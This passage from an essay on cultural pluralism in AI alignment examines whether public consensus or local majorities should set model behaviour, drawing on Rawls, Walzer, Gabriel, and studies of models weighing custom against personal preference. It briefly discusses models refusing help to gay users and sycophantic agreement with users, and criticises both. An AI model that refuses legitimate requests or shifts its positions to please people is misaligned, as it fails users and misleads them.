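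Moderation also removes options from the vote. The researchers left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because training on a constitution could not give the model a way to do so. The reason was sensible, but participants never voted on one of the more controversial things a model might do. A developer that says "the public chose these rules" should therefore publish the proposals it removed and show which rules would change under other reasonable choices.

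### From agreement to permission

When a study finds a behavior that nearly everyone accepts, a developer may reason as follows:

1. Nearly everyone in every locale accepts this behavior.
2. If nearly everyone accepts a behavior, a model may do it.
3. Therefore, a model may do it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument is sound if they are true. Slavery is a good test of the second premise. Many past societies permitted it, and most of their free members saw nothing wrong with it. If a survey had asked free citizens in ancient Rome about a model that helps owners find people who have escaped, and nearly all of them had accepted it, then under the second premise the model would be allowed to help.

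A defender of the argument could fairly say that the survey was faulty because it left out enslaved people. Modern studies leave people out too. Children, for example, rarely rate anything. But including everyone would not make the second premise true, because people sometimes accept their own mistreatment when they have never known anything else. Gabriel warns that we may be making serious moral errors of our own, and that it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality.

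One candidate is hitting children. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. The gap between the two figures shows that behavior is a poor measure of approval. Even near-unanimous approval among adults would not justify a model recommending physical punishment, because children are the ones who get hurt.

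If nearly everyone, including the people affected, accepts a behavior even after hearing the objections to it, a developer has good reason to allow it unless there is evidence of harm. That reason is usually enough for matters such as greetings and tone, where the main risk is annoying people.

### From local rejection to local restriction

The reverse argument is about a single country:

1. Most people in this country reject certain content.
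2. A model should not give people in a country content that most people there reject.
3. Therefore, the model should withhold the content there.

Content about homosexuality is a hard case. Kazeev and Phan cite a 2023 count of 67 countries that criminalize consensual same-sex activity, about a dozen of which may impose the death penalty. Suppose a man in one of these countries asks a model whether being gay is an illness, what to do about a blackmailer, and whether it will write a love story about two men. Suppose also that 90% of raters there would reject a helpful answer to any of these questions.

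Whether being gay is an illness is a question of fact, so the majority's opinion doesn't change the answer. Refusing to help the man who is being blackmailed could put him in danger, while helping him has very little effect on the majority, since the conversation is private. The case for restriction is strongest for the story, because nobody's safety depends on it. But if the model would write the same story about a man and a woman, refusing this one treats gay users worse for the comfort of people who will never read it.

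The second premise is therefore too strong. Local rejection of some content can justify not volunteering it, but not refusing everyone who asks for it. For example, the model need not offer a gay love story to someone who asked for a story without saying what kind.

A law gives the developer a different reason to restrict answers, because its staff could face prosecution. But a law against a sexual act does not necessarily forbid information about it, so the developer should check what the law covers. The wording of any notice to the user also matters. Albergotti imagines a user asking about gay rights and being told that the request violates the country's law. This is more honest than an unexplained refusal, but it could frighten someone who has committed no crime. If the law limits what the service can answer, it would be better for the notice to say that.

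The model's answer should still account for where the man lives, because going to the police about the blackmail could expose him to arrest and his messages could become evidence. Accounting for these risks adapts the answer to local facts without adopting the majority's judgment.

### Rawls, Walzer and Gabriel on agreement

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1987) argues that people with opposing religions and philosophies can live under the same political institutions by sharing a conception of justice for those institutions, which each person supports from within their own beliefs. A Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist might all support freedom of worship, for example, for three different reasons. Rawls contrasts this overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as it suits everyone's interests. He thinks free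 societies will always contain deep disagreement, and that only oppressive state power could maintain agreement on a single religion or philosophy. He doesn't assume that an overlapping consensus is always possible.

Researchers cannot distinguish an overlapping consensus from a truce by ratings alone. Suppose that 90% of raters in each of two countries want a model not to mock any religion. In one country, the raters think all believers deserve respect. In the other, two equally powerful religious groups are afraid of provoking each other, and the agreement may collapse if one of them grows stronger. Researchers could look for the difference by asking raters whether they would still want the rule if their own group were in no danger.

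An overlapping consensus is an agreement among reasonable doctrines, so a view's popularity is not enough to include it. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls calls a doctrine unreasonable if it fails a test of reciprocity, which requires roughly that people propose only terms they think others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. A majority's wish to silence a minority would fail this test however many people shared it. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Rawls also developed the idea for constitutional democracies, so applying it to a product used under every kind of government takes it well beyond its original scope.

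The political theorist Michael Walzer is more doubtful that anyone can write down a neutral core. *Thick and Thin* (Walzer, 1994) begins with television pictures of people marching through Prague in 1989 with signs that said "Truth" and "Justice". Viewers around the world understood at once that the marchers wanted leaders to stop lying and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests, rather than to defend any theory of truth or justice. Walzer calls this shared meaning "thin". When the same people later design a health service, they will draw on a "thick" morality shaped by local history, and won't expect foreigners to copy the result.

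Walzer argues that morality is thick with local detail from the start, rather than built up from a few thin principles. In his account, the thin part becomes visible only on special occasions, such as resistance to tyranny, and no list of minimal principles can be neutral, because it will be written in the terms of somebody's thick morality. On this view, a shared core is an overlap that researchers find between complete moralities, and a developer can't deduce the right local rules from it. The view also fits the finding that PRISM participants asked for truthfulness but meant different things by it.

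Critics worry that a morality rooted in local practice can't condemn that practice. Walzer replied in his 1985 Tanner Lectures that criticism is itself part of everyday morality. His thin morality also prohibits the brutal repression of minorities and majorities under any form of government. That would rule out a model helping the police hunt for gay people, but it leaves open much of what the model should say about homosexuality.

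Gabriel applies Rawls's ideas directly to AI. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He gives three reasons not to rely on each country's own principles. Some countries support oppressive practices, groups with decent but different moralities still come into conflict, and AI may be too global a technology to divide neatly by country. Companies have since made local versions of their AI models, which somewhat weakens the third reason but not the other two.

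Besides human rights and voting, Gabriel suggests Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. Someone who might turn out to be gay in any of the 67 countries would be unlikely to choose a rule that withholds help with blackmail. The method is good for exposing rules that suit only the powerful, but less useful for choosing between formal and informal answers. Since nobody is actually behind the veil, someone also has to judge what people there would choose.

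Gabriel also concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. He cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. However, the meanings of these words varied between documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented.

### Aligning AI with aspirations

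Kazeev and Phan think that surveyed attitudes are the wrong target because people often hold values that sustain the problems they want to escape. In World Values Survey data from Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of respondents said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan see this tolerance as a rational response to corrupt institutions, but a model that adopted it would help keep those institutions corrupt. They make the same argument about rich countries, citing a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services.

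One proposal sets the same minimum standard for every country. A model should solve the user's problem competently while being factually accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law. Beyond that, it should adapt freely. It can change its language, level of formality and assumptions about which country's law applies, and it can adjust its advice where cultures make different but legitimate choices, such as how much to rely on family in old age.

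They discuss the objection that this floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. They reply that each part of the floor has a benchmark outside public opinion. For example, a statement's accuracy can be checked against reality, and the competence of advice against its results. But they accept that relying on such benchmarks is itself a choice rooted in a tradition.

The reply works well for accuracy, but the floor rules out less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They say their commitments keep a model from endorsing caste segregation, but a model could recommend segregated housing without stating a falsehood. By "rule of law" they mean predictable and impartial enforcement, and an unjust law can be enforced that way. They also say attitudes to gender roles have no external benchmark, so their own test could count many of those attitudes as legitimate differences. To exclude discrimination,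 the floor would need a principle of equality or human rights, which would reopen the dispute over who chooses that principle.

Researchers would also have to find out what people aspire to. Kazeev and Phan's evidence that people want accurate and honest AI is also largely survey data about what people say they want. Their argument is therefore a stronger case for asking people different questions than for not asking them.

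Three other papers take different views of the same problem, though none responds directly to Kazeev and Phan. *Justice After Identity* (2026) agrees that preferences are evidence and not the final standard, but seeks a fair procedure for weighing them instead of a fixed list. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a single worldwide doctrine would reproduce one culture's dominance and that global consensus is too much to expect. It calls for systems that can represent several ideas of a good life and reason about the trade-offs. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models should keep disagreement visible. A model should not simply agree with a user on a contested question, and if it changes its position, the user should be able to tell whether it had a reason or was only trying to please. This is compatible with Kazeev and Phan's demand for honesty, but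 it gives much less weight to reaching the right answer in advance.

### The person who disagrees with the country

If 93% of the 50 million adults in a country reject a response, 3.5 million do not. A rule for the country has to cover cases where the user is one of those 3.5 million.

*Whose Norms?* tests how models choose between a person's preference and the custom of the place when the two conflict. In one scenario, an American woman visiting a family in Afghanistan would rather wear a loose scarf around her neck than a hijab that covers her hair. Mistral's model almost always chose the custom, while the Llama and GPT models were the most willing to allow the preference. Mistral's model usually favored the custom even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. The developer's choice of model and training can therefore determine how far people are allowed to depart from local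 custom, whether or not anyone intended this.

On average, the models also gave personal preferences more weight in Western and Latin American settings, and custom more weight in much of Asia and the Middle East. They were least willing to let a person depart from local custom when that person came from the same country as the host. Giving foreigners more leeway may be reasonable for table manners, since a visitor may not know the rules, but for religion, marriage or dress, it gives the least support to the people who have to live with the custom all their lives.

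The researchers also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about some of the scenarios. People agreed with one another least when the scenario was set in their own country. Models were poor at identifying which scenarios divided people. The highest correlation between variation in a model's answers and variation in people's answers was only 0.24. Most of the models were small, so stronger ones may do better. The study was also limited to five countries and scenarios in English.

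The forced choice also leaves out the answer that a good adviser would often give. The model could tell the woman what her hosts expect, what the law requires and what might happen if she ignores either, and then let her decide. A country's ratings can help a developer choose what the model says before it knows anything about the user. If she has said what she wants and nobody else would be seriously harmed, her view should count for more than the average view of the people around her.
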